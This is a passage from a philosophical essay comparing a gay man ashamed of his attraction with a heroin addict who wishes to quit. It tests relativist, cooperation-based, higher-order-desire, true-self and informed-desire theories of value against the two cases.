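Suppose the gay man's congregation condemns his attraction, but his friends would think less of him for hiding it. If "good" means "approved by his society", there is no single answer to whether his relationship is good. This situation is common because most people belong to a family, a workplace and perhaps a religion, whose norms sometimes conflict. A critic of *Human Values ≠ Goodness* made a similar point against Wentworth, arguing that different egregores push for different and often contradictory values.

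Harman's answer is good as a description of the conflict. He mentions Sophocles's Antigone, who buries her brother as religion and family require, although the king has forbidden it. If she accepts both moralities, "she ought to bury him" can be true in relation to one and "she ought not to" in relation to the other. These judgments don't conflict, just as the same animal can be large for a chihuahua and small for a dog.

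Antigone still has to decide what to do. Harman believes that practical reasoning roughly means making one's intentions, beliefs and desires more coherent while changing them as little as possible. The gay man could use this method to choose between his congregation and his friends. But if he has built his marriage, his work and most of his friendships around the church, the smallest change may be to give up the man he loves. The method would then favour whichever group had already shaped more of his life.

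Relativism also affects how the gay man argues with his pastor. If each man judges relative to his own morality, the pastor's "it is wrong" and the gay man's "it isn't" can both be true, and the two don't disagree. Harman replies that people who make such judgments normally presuppose that they share a morality, so they do mean to disagree. If they discover that they share too little, he says, they have to stop making these judgments to each other. That would end many arguments that both sides think are worth having.

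### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore offered a general test for definitions of "good". One such definition is "approved by my society". Someone who understands all these words can still ask, "My society approves of this, but is it good?", as the gay man does when he doubts the norm. If the definition were correct, Moore thought, the question would be as pointless as "My society approves of this, but does my society approve of it?" Since it isn't pointless, "good" does not mean "approved by my society".

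One reply is that a question may seem open because its answer is not obvious. A person can understand the word "water" without knowing that water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be social approval, even though the words differ in meaning. This is a fair objection to Moore, but chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and a relativist needs comparable evidence about goodness. Societies generally approve of what they call good, but this is not enough evidence, because it would also be true if they were trying to identify something independent of their approval and sometimes failing.

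Harman gives a different reply. He concedes that many people use moral words on the assumption that the same principles apply to everyone, but he proposes changing that usage, much as Einstein kept words such as "mass" and "simultaneous" but dropped a false assumption behind them. Harman can therefore accept the result of Moore's test as showing what people mean now. But he then has to show that the ordinary assumption is false, which requires finding people who reject a moral demand without being ignorant, irrational or confused. He suggests that the Hopi, as the philosopher Richard Brandt described them, did not accept as strong a demand against hurting animals as middle-class Americans did, and that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing. Harman considers such cases obvious but recognizes that other people do not.

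### The defence from cooperation

Social approval may deserve respect for its effects even if it does not define goodness. A commenter on *Human Values ≠ Goodness* argued that much of what Wentworth calls goodness is how society gets people to cooperate, so that other people get what they want too.

Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. Keep her payoffs, except that someone who defects against a cooperator now gets 5 instead of 4. Suppose that upbringing has made one player feel guilty whenever she defects, and that the guilt costs her an amount *g*, measured in the same units:

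| Her payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 − *g* | 1 − *g* |

Without guilt, both players defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. Guilt changes her best choice as follows:

- If the other person cooperates, she does better by cooperating when 3 > 5 − *g*, which means *g* > 2.
- If the other person defects, she does better by cooperating when 0 > 1 − *g*, which means *g* > 1.

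Her guilt must therefore lower her payoff by more than 2 to make cooperation the better choice in both cases. If both people would feel that much guilt about cheating, both cooperate and get 3, and neither feels guilty. A smaller amount of guilt can make things worse. At *g* = 1.5, she cheats someone who cooperates, because she gets 3.5 instead of 3, but cooperates with someone who cheats, because she gets 0 instead of −0.5.

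Most people probably feel guiltier about letting down a partner who cooperated than about defecting against a cheat. A player who feels guilt only about letting down a cooperator will, if that guilt is greater than 2, cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, like Bicchieri's norm follower.

Someone who feels no guilt can exploit people who always cooperate, scoring 5 while they score 0. So everyone has a selfish reason to teach other people to feel guilt, and Wentworth agrees that this is why people teach one another not to steal.

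In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the broader theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They examined records of 60 societies for judgments about cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and deferring to superiors, and found that people overwhelmingly considered it good. This supports Benedict's guess that all societies share a minimum of morality. But because Curry and his colleagues looked for cooperative behaviour, their result cannot show what proportion of a society's norms serve cooperation.

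### Norms that spread for other reasons

Wentworth accepts that claims about goodness can spread by encouraging cooperation, but he says they also spread in several other ways. He thinks that people with strong feelings of disgust spread rules about cleanliness to make everyone else less gross, and he suspects that the same feelings are behind the condemnation of gay men. He finds rules about obedience and respect for elders suspiciously convenient for parents and teachers. Other norms spread for political reasons.

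The commenter answered that people's own yearnings often fail to stop them from cheating, and that moral teaching makes them cooperate even when they don't feel like it. Wentworth replied that moral teaching doesn't reliably track cooperation either, and asked why anyone should defend all of it instead of keeping the parts that discourage cheating. The commenter didn't object to improving the message, but compared morality to a radio station and asked whether the police or money would keep people honest if everybody stopped listening.

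Wentworth returned to the dispute in *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), comparing it to an old argument about religion. A believer says that societies work better when most people share a faith. An atheist can agree that trust matters without accepting the whole Bible, including the story in which the Israelites kill everyone in Jericho. A reader asked how anyone selects the good parts, since a new set of norms must compete with established ones and being good may not help it spread.

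I think Wentworth is right about what justifies a norm. The usefulness of a rule against theft doesn't support a rule against homosexuality, even if the same parents teach both. The commenter may still be right about how people learn norms. If children become honest partly by learning to respect everything their elders say, it could be hard to remove one rule without weakening others. Neither side offered evidence on this.

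Social pressure can also work against cooperation. Rand's *How Do You Change People's Minds About What Is Right And Wrong?* describes places where people punish those who cooperate, so everyone would do better if they could act anonymously. Similarly, enough guilt will make someone follow any rule, whether or not the rule helps anybody.

Someone who claims that norms promote cooperation can try to explain apparent exceptions as hidden bargains. Another commenter suggested that obedience might be what a child gives in a bargain with its parents, because people who expected a disrespectful and unmanageable child might decide not to have one. Curry and colleagues likewise count deference to superiors as cooperative. Some of these explanations may be correct, but if a theorist can describe every norm as a bargain, the claim that norms promote cooperation no longer helps us judge any of them.

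### Cooperation and the two men

The cooperation test distinguishes the typical heroin addict from the typical gay man. An addict may steal, break promises or neglect his children to get heroin, so a norm against heroin can protect the people who depend on him. Two men who live together do not cheat anyone by doing so, and they may help each other for decades. Neighbours who claim that the relationship threatens the birth rate or the army have to provide evidence, and Benedict's examples of societies that gave such men honoured roles count against the claim. The test also does well with someone whose sexual fetish we dislike. If he pursues it only with willing adults, our disgust doesn't show that he has defected on anyone.

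However, the addict fails the test only because of what he does to other people. If he were rich, lived alone, got pure heroin from a doctor and kept all his promises, he would pass as easily as the gay man does. Many people would still think his life was going badly, but they could not justify that judgment by appealing to cooperation.

The test also depends on whose cooperation counts, because members of a group can cooperate to attack outsiders. Benedict describes a Kwakiutl chief, on the northwest coast of North America, whose sister and niece died on a journey, either from bad whiskey or because their boat capsized. His warriors killed seven men and two children in their sleep, without trying to connect them to the deaths, and "felt good" when they came home. The test protects animals no better than outsiders, because animals cannot take part in agreements, so the sadist's victims are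 protected only if enough people care about them.

A norm can also benefit most of a group by harming a few of its members. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, condemning homosexuality gives 95 people a sense of solidarity worth 1 unit each and harms the other five, who are gay, by 10 units each. The village gains 95 − 50 = 45 units overall, so the norm passes a test of total gain but fails a test that requires every member to gain. The prisoner's dilemma supports only the stricter test, because both of its players move from 1 to 3 and neither is harmed for the other's benefit.

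The stricter test also has a problem. If every member must benefit from a rule, a very skilful thief can veto a rule against theft, because he may lose more from it than he gains. Most people would say that his loss doesn't count because he would be taking what belongs to others, whereas the gay man takes nothing from anyone. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on a view about what people are entitled to, which a theorist must defend before she can use cooperation to judge norms.

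Harman's relativism cannot easily supply such a view, because he thinks moral agreements result from implicit bargaining, which favours the strong. A relativist may answer that an unequal bargain still counts as one, and that people with little power accept it because they would do worse without it. On that account, a gay minority that could make trouble for the majority would get better terms than one that could not, even if condemnation hurt the men in both equally.

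## What a person wants to want

A heroin addict can crave the drug and also wish that he didn't. Theorists who count only the strength of felt desires treat this wish as one more desire to add to the total, while those who count only social approval give it no authority of its own. Several philosophers have instead given it a special role, favoring the desires a person endorses when his desires conflict.

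Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known view of this kind in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He called the desire that moves someone to act that person's will. Some second-order desires are desires to have a certain desire without acting on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug. Other second-order desires are desires for a particular desire to be one's will. An unwilling addict, for example, wants to be moved by his desire to stay clean and not by his craving. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and he called anyone who has none a wanton. A wanton addict may have conflicting desires, but he does not care which one prevails.

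Frankfurt wanted to explain what free will is. Nobody stops the unwilling addict from buying heroin, so in one sense he can do what he wants. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an introduction to the view, distinguishes this freedom of action from freedom of the will, which is the freedom to want what one wants to want. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will, so he can sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug.

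Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is just as unable to stop but would try to restore his craving if it began to fade. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that both addicts lack control over what they do and differ only in whether they express themselves by doing it. A gay man who is glad of his attraction has the same structure of desires as the willing addict, and one who is ashamed of it has that of the unwilling addict. Frankfurt can therefore distinguish a man who welcomes his desire from one who rejects it, but he cannot distinguish an addict's craving from a gay man's attraction if both men feel the same way about their desires.

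Frankfurt might not have minded this, because his subject was freedom and responsibility. Sayre-McCord and Smith mention in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* that he later argued against using his account to explain what it is to value something, though other philosophers have thought that valuing was what needed explaining.

### Valuing and wanting

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson distinguished between desiring something and thinking it good. In his examples, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Both see no value at all in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson noted that this is incompatible with Perry's theory, on which any interest gives its object value.

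On Watson's account, a person's values are roughly the principles and ends that he would say, calmly and without deceiving himself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He uses these values and his factual beliefs to judge what to do, all things considered. He is free when these judgments determine what he does. A kleptomaniac is unfree because his desire to steal moves him regardless of what he judges he should do.

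Watson describes a case much like the gay man's, in which a man thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and a sign of his corrupt nature. Watson compares him with a celibate who sees something good in sex but decides that he will live a more fulfilling life without it. The celibate gives up something good, even if he gains far more, while the first man, in his own view, loses nothing because he sees no reason at all for sexual activity.

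Watson admits that a frustrated desire can still give this man a reason, since frustration is unpleasant. But it is a reason to get rid of the desire, which tranquilizers or cold showers might do as well as satisfying it would. This seems right for an addict in withdrawal, who might be better off with a treatment that ended his craving than with another dose. It sounds much worse for the gay man, because it implies that a pill to remove his attraction would serve him as well as a partner he loved.

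Watson has a partial answer, because he does not treat every moral feeling as a value. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of moving away from his family, or recoil from divorce, while seeing no good reason to stay. Watson attributes such an attitude to upbringing alone and thinks it is no more a value than hunger is, even if the person expresses it in moral language. Similarly, someone with a puritan upbringing may judge that sexual pleasure is worth pursuing and still feel inhibited.

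This covers the gay man who has stopped believing in the norm but is still in its grip, as Gibbard would put it. His shame is not one of his values, though his attraction may be. But the man who believes that the devil is responsible for his desires has made a calm judgment that he would defend, not just kept a leftover feeling. That judgment meets Watson's definition of a value even if his upbringing led him to it, and so does the addict's judgment that he ought to live without heroin.

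In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed instead that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is again an addict, who desires his high but wishes he did not. The addict feels no desire for an ordinary, sober state of mind, but he desires to desire it, so on this account he values it. This also explains the commenter who endorsed helping sick friends but felt no yearning to deliver their groceries. The commenter may well wish they looked forward to it.

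Lewis added a condition that distinguishes a value from something a person happens to value. We must be disposed to value it when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, meaning that we imagine vividly and thoroughly what it would be like. Wentworth's method also relies on imagination, but he asks whether people yearn for what they imagine, while Lewis asks whether they would want to want it.

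The condition could help the gay man. Perhaps he has only pictured sex with men as a sin followed by disgrace. If he imagined twenty years of ordinary life with a man he loved, he might find that he wanted to keep his attraction. But he could also see how happy that life would be and conclude that the temptation was greater than he had thought. Imagining the life can teach him what it would be like, but not whether God forbids it. The addict already knows what heroin is like, and a vivid reminder may weaken his wish to stop.

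Without further conditions, all three accounts apply to both men in the same way, because each man wants his desire not to move him, judges its object worthless, and does not desire to desire it.

### An endless series of desires

Another problem with appealing to endorsement is that a second-order volition is itself a desire, and Watson asks why it should have any special authority. Suppose that the gay man wants his attraction not to move him, but also wishes that he could stop fighting it. Both wishes are about his first-order desires, so neither has a higher order than the other. If he appeals to a third-order desire, the same problem may arise. Watson complains that adding higher-order desires only adds more competing desires. A person could even be a wanton about his second-order desires, having them without caring which prevails.

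Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, arguing that someone may identify with a desire so decisively that no question about higher orders remains. Watson found this either arbitrary or self-defeating. If deciding to stop asking is enough, a person could stop at any order. If the commitment matters for some other reason, then the important notion is commitment rather than the order of the desires. Watson thought that people usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. They ask what is worth doing, and once they have an answer, they want the corresponding desire to move them to act.

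In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt likened a decisive commitment to the decision to stop checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures, gets the same result twice and has no remaining doubt could go on checking forever. Stopping is not arbitrary, because he expects further checks to agree. In the same way, a person who has resolved a conflict in his desires can be wholehearted. Frankfurt's later account requires that he be satisfied with his higher-order desire. Sayre-McCord and Smith interpret this satisfaction as having no aversion of a still higher order to that desire. Because satisfaction is the absence of an aversion, it needs no further desire to support it, and the series of higher-order desires can end.

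This is a reasonable answer to the regress, but it does little to distinguish the paired cases. A gay man who partly wants to keep his attraction is not wholehearted in rejecting it, so Frankfurt need not call the attraction alien. But many addicts are just as torn, and miss the drug even while they try to give it up. Wholeheartedness may also be easiest for people who have never met an alternative. A man raised in a small sect who has never heard anyone defend love between men may reject his attraction without reservation.

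The philosopher Michael Bratman replaced higher-order desires with policies. On his account, a desire is a person's own if he has an intention or policy of treating it as a reason when he decides what to do. Such policies organize a life over many years, so they seem to represent the person better than a passing wish does. But an addict in recovery may have a firm policy of never treating his craving as a reason, and a gay man in a religious order may have the same policy about his attraction to men.

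Sayre-McCord and Smith respond that the earlier accounts conflate the question of which desires are in fact a person's own with the question of which desires should guide that person. They think an alcoholic may sincerely want to stop drinking even though her desire to drink is so central to who she is that she could not honestly disown it. On their account, a desire is a person's own if it is robust, meaning that it stays stable through experience, new information and reflection. An addict's craving and her wish to be rid of it may both be robust, and so both be her own. Sayre-McCord and Smith insist that robustness has no normative significance in itself, because a desire may be stable for good reasons or because of addiction or childhood trauma.

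### Mistakes about what one wants to want

The LessWrong commenter who posed the paired cases also proposed a way to distinguish them. People can be wrong about what they want, so presumably they can also be wrong about what they want to want. The commenter noted in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that someone's description of his second-order desires may not match his actual ones. On this proposal, the self-hating addict is right about what he wants to want, and the self-hating man with a stigmatized sexual desire is wrong.

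The proposal is attractive because it does not require anyone to approve of the desire, so the verdict can stay the same when the example changes from the gay man's attraction to a fetish. But the commenter only sketched the proposal and did not say what would make the gay man's belief false.

Perhaps the gay man lacks the second-order desire, and says he wants his attraction to disappear because people expect him to say so, when he really wants his mother to keep speaking to him. One could test this by asking him to imagine that his mother knew and did not mind. If his wish to change vanished, he seems to have wanted her acceptance all along. But wanting something as a means is still wanting it. A man who wants money only to pay his rent isn't mistaken when he says he wants money. The addict, too, may want to stop craving heroin as a means to keep his job and see his daughter. Alicorn's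 Mimi might not mind craving a harmless version of the drug. If a wish counts only when a person has it for its own sake, the addict could be as mistaken as the gay man.

Or perhaps the gay man does wish to change, but the wish is less stable than he thinks. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe enthusiasts who move from one fad to the next, sure each time that they have found what they were looking for. Their enthusiasm is real, but they are wrong to think it is characteristic of them. The gay man could be making the same mistake about his wish. He might lose it after two years with a partner in a tolerant city, while the addict's wish to stop might only grow stronger after two years without heroin.

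This version gives the commenter's claim a clear meaning, and researchers could test it by following people over time. It probably describes many gay men correctly, but it has exceptions in both directions. Some addicts' wish to quit disappears every evening, while some religious men wish for decades that they were not attracted to men, despite knowing happy gay couples and the arguments against their church. If stability is the test, such a man is right about what he wants to want. A theorist could answer that his upbringing has made him unable to reconsider, but that is an objection to how he acquired the wish, not to his description of it.

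A commenter on Alicorn's post raised another possibility about Larry, that he wants to be rid of his attraction only because he is mistaken about homosexuality. In that case, he is still right about what he wants to want, so the commenter's original claim is false of him. To correct for mistakes like the one about homosexuality, some theorists ask what an ideally informed adviser would choose for a person.

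The proposal therefore works for some men and not for others, so anyone who applies it needs evidence about the particular man. Without such evidence, it is easy to abuse. For example, a pastor can tell a contented gay man that deep down he longs to change, or a dealer can tell an addict that he doesn't really want to quit.

### When the judgment is at fault

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes Jim is another person's property and that helping him is a kind of theft. Huck's conscience troubles him more and more as Jim gets closer to freedom, and he sets out to report Jim. But when two men ask who is on the raft, Huck cannot bring himself to tell them. He lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for being weak.

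Jonathan Bennett discussed the episode in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Huck's considered judgment, his conscience and his society all agree, and only his sympathy for Jim opposes them. If we side with what a person endorses, we have to call Huck's sympathy an alien force that overcame him, but most readers think it was the best thing about him. Bennett contrasted Huck with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who felt some sympathy for his victims but thought duty required him to overcome it. Bennett concluded that people should use their sympathies to check their moral principles. He did not recommend always following sympathy, because it can mislead people too, and principles are useful partly because they guard against this.

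Sayre-McCord and Smith explain Huck's action by his responsiveness to reasons. His days with Jim give him plenty of evidence of their common humanity, and his desires and actions respond to that evidence even though his moral beliefs do not. They conclude that Huck acts freely but not autonomously, since autonomy also requires acting on one's values.

Judgments about oneself can go wrong in the same way. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) discusses two cases from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. In the first, Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian and is so frightened that she never wants to act on her desire for women. Arpaly remarks that if Lynn read the philosophical literature, she would probably conclude that this desire was not truly her own. The second case begins with a passage by Christine Korsgaard in which someone wants a piece of cake, considers whether the desire is really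 a reason to eat it, decides that it is not worth the calories, and walks away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly observes that this could be the inner monologue of a woman with severe anorexia who weighs less than eighty-five pounds. The woman feels in control of her desires, but her friends can see that the illness is controlling her.

The anorexic woman is particularly troubling for theories of endorsement when we compare her with the addict. Both are ill, but he craves something he rejects on reflection, while she rejects on reflection something she badly needs. No general rule that favors reflection over appetite, or appetite over reflection, gives the right answer for both. Raibley quotes the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who wrote that "there is no second-order magic". People can make the same errors in forming desires about their desires as in forming ordinary desires.

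In *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999), Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed looking at the whole personality instead. They hold that a person deserves more praise for a good action, or more blame for a bad one, the better its motives are integrated with the rest of him. A motive is well integrated if it is deep-seated and does not conflict with his other deep-seated beliefs and desires. Huck's concern for Jim fits his affection for Jim and much else in his character, while his belief about property is mostly something others taught him to say. So he deserves credit for helping Jim, even though he thinks it is wrong.

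This view would separate the paired cases in many lives. A gay man's attraction may fit his hope for companionship and his warmest friendships, while an addict's craving conflicts with nearly everything else he cares about. But how well a desire is integrated depends on the rest of the person's life. If a preacher has built his work, marriage and friendships on resisting his attraction to men, the attraction conflicts with most of what he has. After twenty years of heroin addiction, a man's only friends may be other users, and his whole routine may revolve around the drug. Arpaly and Schroeder would not conclude that heroin is good for him, because their theory concerns praise and blame. Likewise, they can say that a sadist is more blameworthy for his cruelty if it runs all through his character, without implying that cruelty has any value.

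### Values that fit a person's emotions

Valerie Tiberius applies a similar idea to well-being. In *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018), she describes values as relatively stable patterns of desire, emotion and judgment. Someone who fully values music wants to hear and play it, enjoys it, is sad when he has to give it up, and thinks it gives him good reasons to act. His life goes well to the extent that he fulfils such values, provided he can fulfil them together over time.

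Her account gives the judgment a place without letting it decide alone. The attitudes of the two men might look like this:

| | Desire | Emotion | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay man: love with a man | Strong | Joy and tenderness, mixed with shame | Against |
| Gay man: life without the attraction | Only as an escape from shame | Relief, but also emptiness | For |
| Addict: heroin | Strong | Brief relief, then guilt | Against |
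| Addict: life without heroin | Weak while he craves the drug | Hope, and love for his daughter | For |

None of these is a complete value yet, because in every row at least one attitude is missing or conflicts with the others. The addict can hope that his desires will gradually catch up with his judgment, as they do for many people who recover. The gay man has little hope of this, because attempts to change sexual orientation rarely seem to succeed. He could more easily change his judgment to fit his attraction, which would give him a value he could fulfil. Tiberius can therefore recommend opposite changes to the two men without relying on whether society approves.

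The recommendation depends on the man. Someone whose faith is the centre of his life may lose more by abandoning it than he would gain from a relationship. There is also a question of whether his goal is fully one of his values until he changes. Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias argue that it is not if it does not suit his emotional nature, because he is unlikely to go on identifying with it. Raibley replies that Lynn and the anorexic woman may identify steadily with their goals. He thinks the conflict between their goals and their emotional nature is bad for them in itself, whether or not it makes the goals unstable.

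Raibley first held that people do well when they realize the values they endorse, but he revised this view because of such cases. He now holds that people fare well to the degree that they resemble a model of someone who functions well as an agent. This model agent realizes his values and is healthy enough to continue doing so. He can realize his values together, and he adjusts them in response to evidence, including evidence about his own feelings. His values also conflict little with the drives and emotions he cannot easily change.

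Lynn falls short of this model. Raibley allows that a religious commitment might complicate the case, but he says that if she has no religious objection and mainly fears disapproval, she is ignoring evidence that many gay people live happily and that plenty of others would accept her. Avoiding women also brings her no joy, only a feeling of safety. But the conflict condition alone would not distinguish her from the addict, whose craving is also hard to change. If values ought to fit desires that are hard to change, the addict could end his conflict by learning to approve of heroin.

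Raibley's discussion of anorexia suggests why this would be a bad solution. The anorexic woman is destroying her health, and with it her ability to work, care for people and keep her friends. Heroin can do similar damage, but loving a woman does none to Lynn. This seems to be the right sort of difference, although it is smaller for an addict with a safe supply and a steady job. The model also needs a standard of healthy functioning, which Raibley proposes taking from medicine and psychology, among other fields. But psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder in 1960, so a psychiatrist then could have used the same theory to advise Lynn to change her desires.

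### Observers and the "true self"

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who runs experiments on how people think about the true self, uses the example of Mark Pierpont, a preacher who urged gay people to resist their attractions and struggled with his own. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes Knobe's suggestion that people's views about the real Pierpont depend on whether they think a gay life is worth living. It also quotes a reply by Noah Millman, who guessed that Pierpont would see his real self as the one in conflict, since both the desires and the repression came from him. Big Think's *True Selves and Closet Cases* discusses whether a person's true self consists of his desires or his values. Knobe suggests that most people do not consistently choose either.

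George Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In their first study, about 130 participants imagined someone very different from themselves whose behaviour had changed in a morally good, bad or neutral way, then judged whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self or only a "surface self". Participants were more likely to see the true self in changes for the better. In the second study, of about 200 people, some changes fitted liberal values and others fitted conservative ones. Liberals and conservatives were each more likely than the other group to see the true self in changes that fitted their own values.

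Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies online with 803 Americans after registering their plan. The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
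|---|---|---|
| Moral direction of the change, when choosing between true and surface self | .39 (.25 to .51) | .20 (.16 to .23) |
| Moral direction of the change, when rating on a scale | .33 (.19 to .45) | .22 (.15 to .25) |
| Match between the change and the participant's politics | .04 (.00 to .11) | .35 (.29 to .41) |

The first effect was smaller than in the original study but still large. The political effect was far larger, but the comparison is not exact because Lee and Feldman used a different rating scale for the second study, removed names and genders from the stories, and let participants describe themselves as something other than liberal or conservative. Lee and Feldman also asked participants how well each change fitted social norms. People saw slightly more of the true self in changes that they thought society favoured, with most correlations between .07 and .30. Even a correlation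 of .30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so perceived norms predicted these judgments poorly.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe's third study is the most relevant to the gay man because it included a conflict between homosexuality and religious conviction. They reported that the tendency to see the true self as good did not depend on whether a feeling or a belief caused the behaviour. Lee and Feldman did not repeat that study, partly because its subject is sensitive in the United States and attitudes to it are changing quickly. Their replication therefore provides evidence about the general tendency, but not directly about Pierpont's kind of conflict.

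The tendency could also distort attempts to apply Watson's theory. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, describe earlier findings that people's beliefs about what someone values depend on whether they think that person's behaviour is good. An observer trying to report what Pierpont values may therefore report what the observer thinks he ought to value.

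Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, applies the research to Frankfurt's own example. Sandra craves heroin and wishes she did not, and people tend to say the craving is not part of her true self. In Knobe's reversed case, Sandra feels an aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug and she wants to fit in. People do not regard the aversion as foreign to her, even though she rejects it just as she rejected the craving. Knobe concludes that the intuition about the craving depends on the badness of heroin and has nothing to do with what Sandra wants to want.

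The reversed case changes more than Knobe acknowledges. Sandra now wants to change only to please her friends, and Frankfurt's defenders could say that this wish is too shallow to count as identification. Knobe's third case avoids this problem. A student feels drawn to one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she ought to concentrate on another. Neither subject seems morally better. According to Knobe, most people then think her attraction to the first subject expresses her true self, though he gives no figures for this case. If he is right, people give reflective endorsement less weight than theories such as Frankfurt's do, at least when morality is not involved.

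Many people feel that the addict's wish to change comes from his true self, while the gay man's wish comes from somewhere else. Given these findings, that feeling may only reflect a prior belief that heroin is bad and that love between men is not. This weakens the argument that the feeling is evidence of a difference in how the two men's desires fit together.

The prior belief may still be correct. People may think heroin is bad for the addict because it is, and their moral judgment may lead them to the right conclusion about which of his desires he should act on. But they cannot use their sense of his true self as independent support for that judgment. The commenter's verdict on fetishes may be an exception, since the commenter disapproved of the desires but still sided with them against the wishes of people who wanted to be rid of them. One person's report is weak evidence, though, and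 someone can dislike a fetish while believing that sexual desires in general deserve more respect than drug cravings. An experiment could test how common such verdicts are by describing a man who wants to lose a desire, varying only what he desires, and comparing the answers of people who approve of the desire with those of people who disapprove.

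## What a person would want if fully informed

A gay man may wish he weren't attracted to men because he believes the attraction is an illness, or that acting on it will send him to hell. If the belief is false, the wish seems to lose much of its authority, however firmly he endorses it. Many philosophers have therefore tried to equate what is good for a person with his informed desires, which are what he would want after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them.

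Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two everyday examples in which what a person actually desires differs from what is good for them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. Sobel traces the solution to Mill, who held that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Theorists who follow Mill still think that things are good for a person because he desires them, but they count only the desires he would have if he knew what he was choosing between.

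### Exposing a desire to the facts

Richard Brandt worked out one such procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and called it cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant available facts to mind, as vividly as he can and at the moments when they matter. A desire or aversion is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this process. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who would already prefer to go if he were not averse to leaving. If cognitive psychotherapy would extinguish the aversion, the professor should discount it.

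Brandt borrowed the idea of extinction from research on conditioning. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell gradually stops when food no longer follows, and Brandt expected a mistaken aversion to weaken in a similar way when someone repeatedly confronted it with the facts. He wanted any change to come from facts and logic alone, so he ruled out rewards, punishments, moral language and the prestige of a therapist. By that standard, a preacher's warnings or a doctor's electric shocks don't test whether the gay man's attraction is rational, even if they frighten him.

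Brandt expected full information to weaken four kinds of attitude. Some depend on false beliefs. Some generalize from untypical experience, like a fear of all dogs after one bite. Others are strong because of early deprivation, like the greed of someone who grew up hungry. The fourth kind is desires and aversions that a culture arouses artificially. People pick these up from parents, teachers or friends, and could not have acquired them from experience of the thing itself. A boy who learns to recoil at the thought of two men kissing, years before he knowingly meets a gay man, has an aversion of this kind.

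The addict also learned as a child that heroin was shameful, but several years of overdoses, debts and missed birthdays could have made him averse to it even if he hadn't. The gay man's case is harder. If his neighbours beat him whenever they see him with a man, he may well become averse to relationships with men, and a theorist has to decide whether the beatings are part of "the thing itself". Brandt's category gives the expected answer, that the aversion is artificial, only if they are not. An artificial origin only makes an attitude suspect, and the test is still whether the attitude would survive full information.

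Vivid facts are unlikely to remove the attraction to men, and they may not remove the craving either. Many addicts have watched friends die of overdoses and still crave heroin. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a book chapter on the theory, considers a twenty-year-old who knows that he will be terrified of lung cancer at sixty, but finds sixty too far away to worry about. Facts and logic can protect him only if they can weaken his overwhelming present desire. If they cannot, Brandt has to call the desire rational. The chapter also objects that the procedure distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, but does not show which desires are rational. An addict who knows all the facts may still have both his craving and his wish to lose it, and he still needs some way to choose between them.

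### An informed adviser

Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), gives a person, *A*, an idealized version of himself, *A*+, as an adviser. *A*+ is *A* with full information about himself and his circumstances, perfect powers of imagination, and perfect skill at choosing means to his ends. *A*+ considers what he "would want his non-idealized self *A* to want" if he were in *A*'s actual situation (quoted in the 2007 blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*). Whatever he would want *A* to want is good for *A*, at least apart from moral considerations.

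In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk is hard for him to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

Railton asks what *A*+ would want for *A*, rather than for himself, because becoming fully informed changes a person's needs. A fully informed addict would not need a leaflet about treatment, since he would already know everything in it. He might also have lost his craving while learning all this, in which case he would not want methadone either, though the actual addict may need both. Philosophers call overlooking such changes the conditional fallacy.

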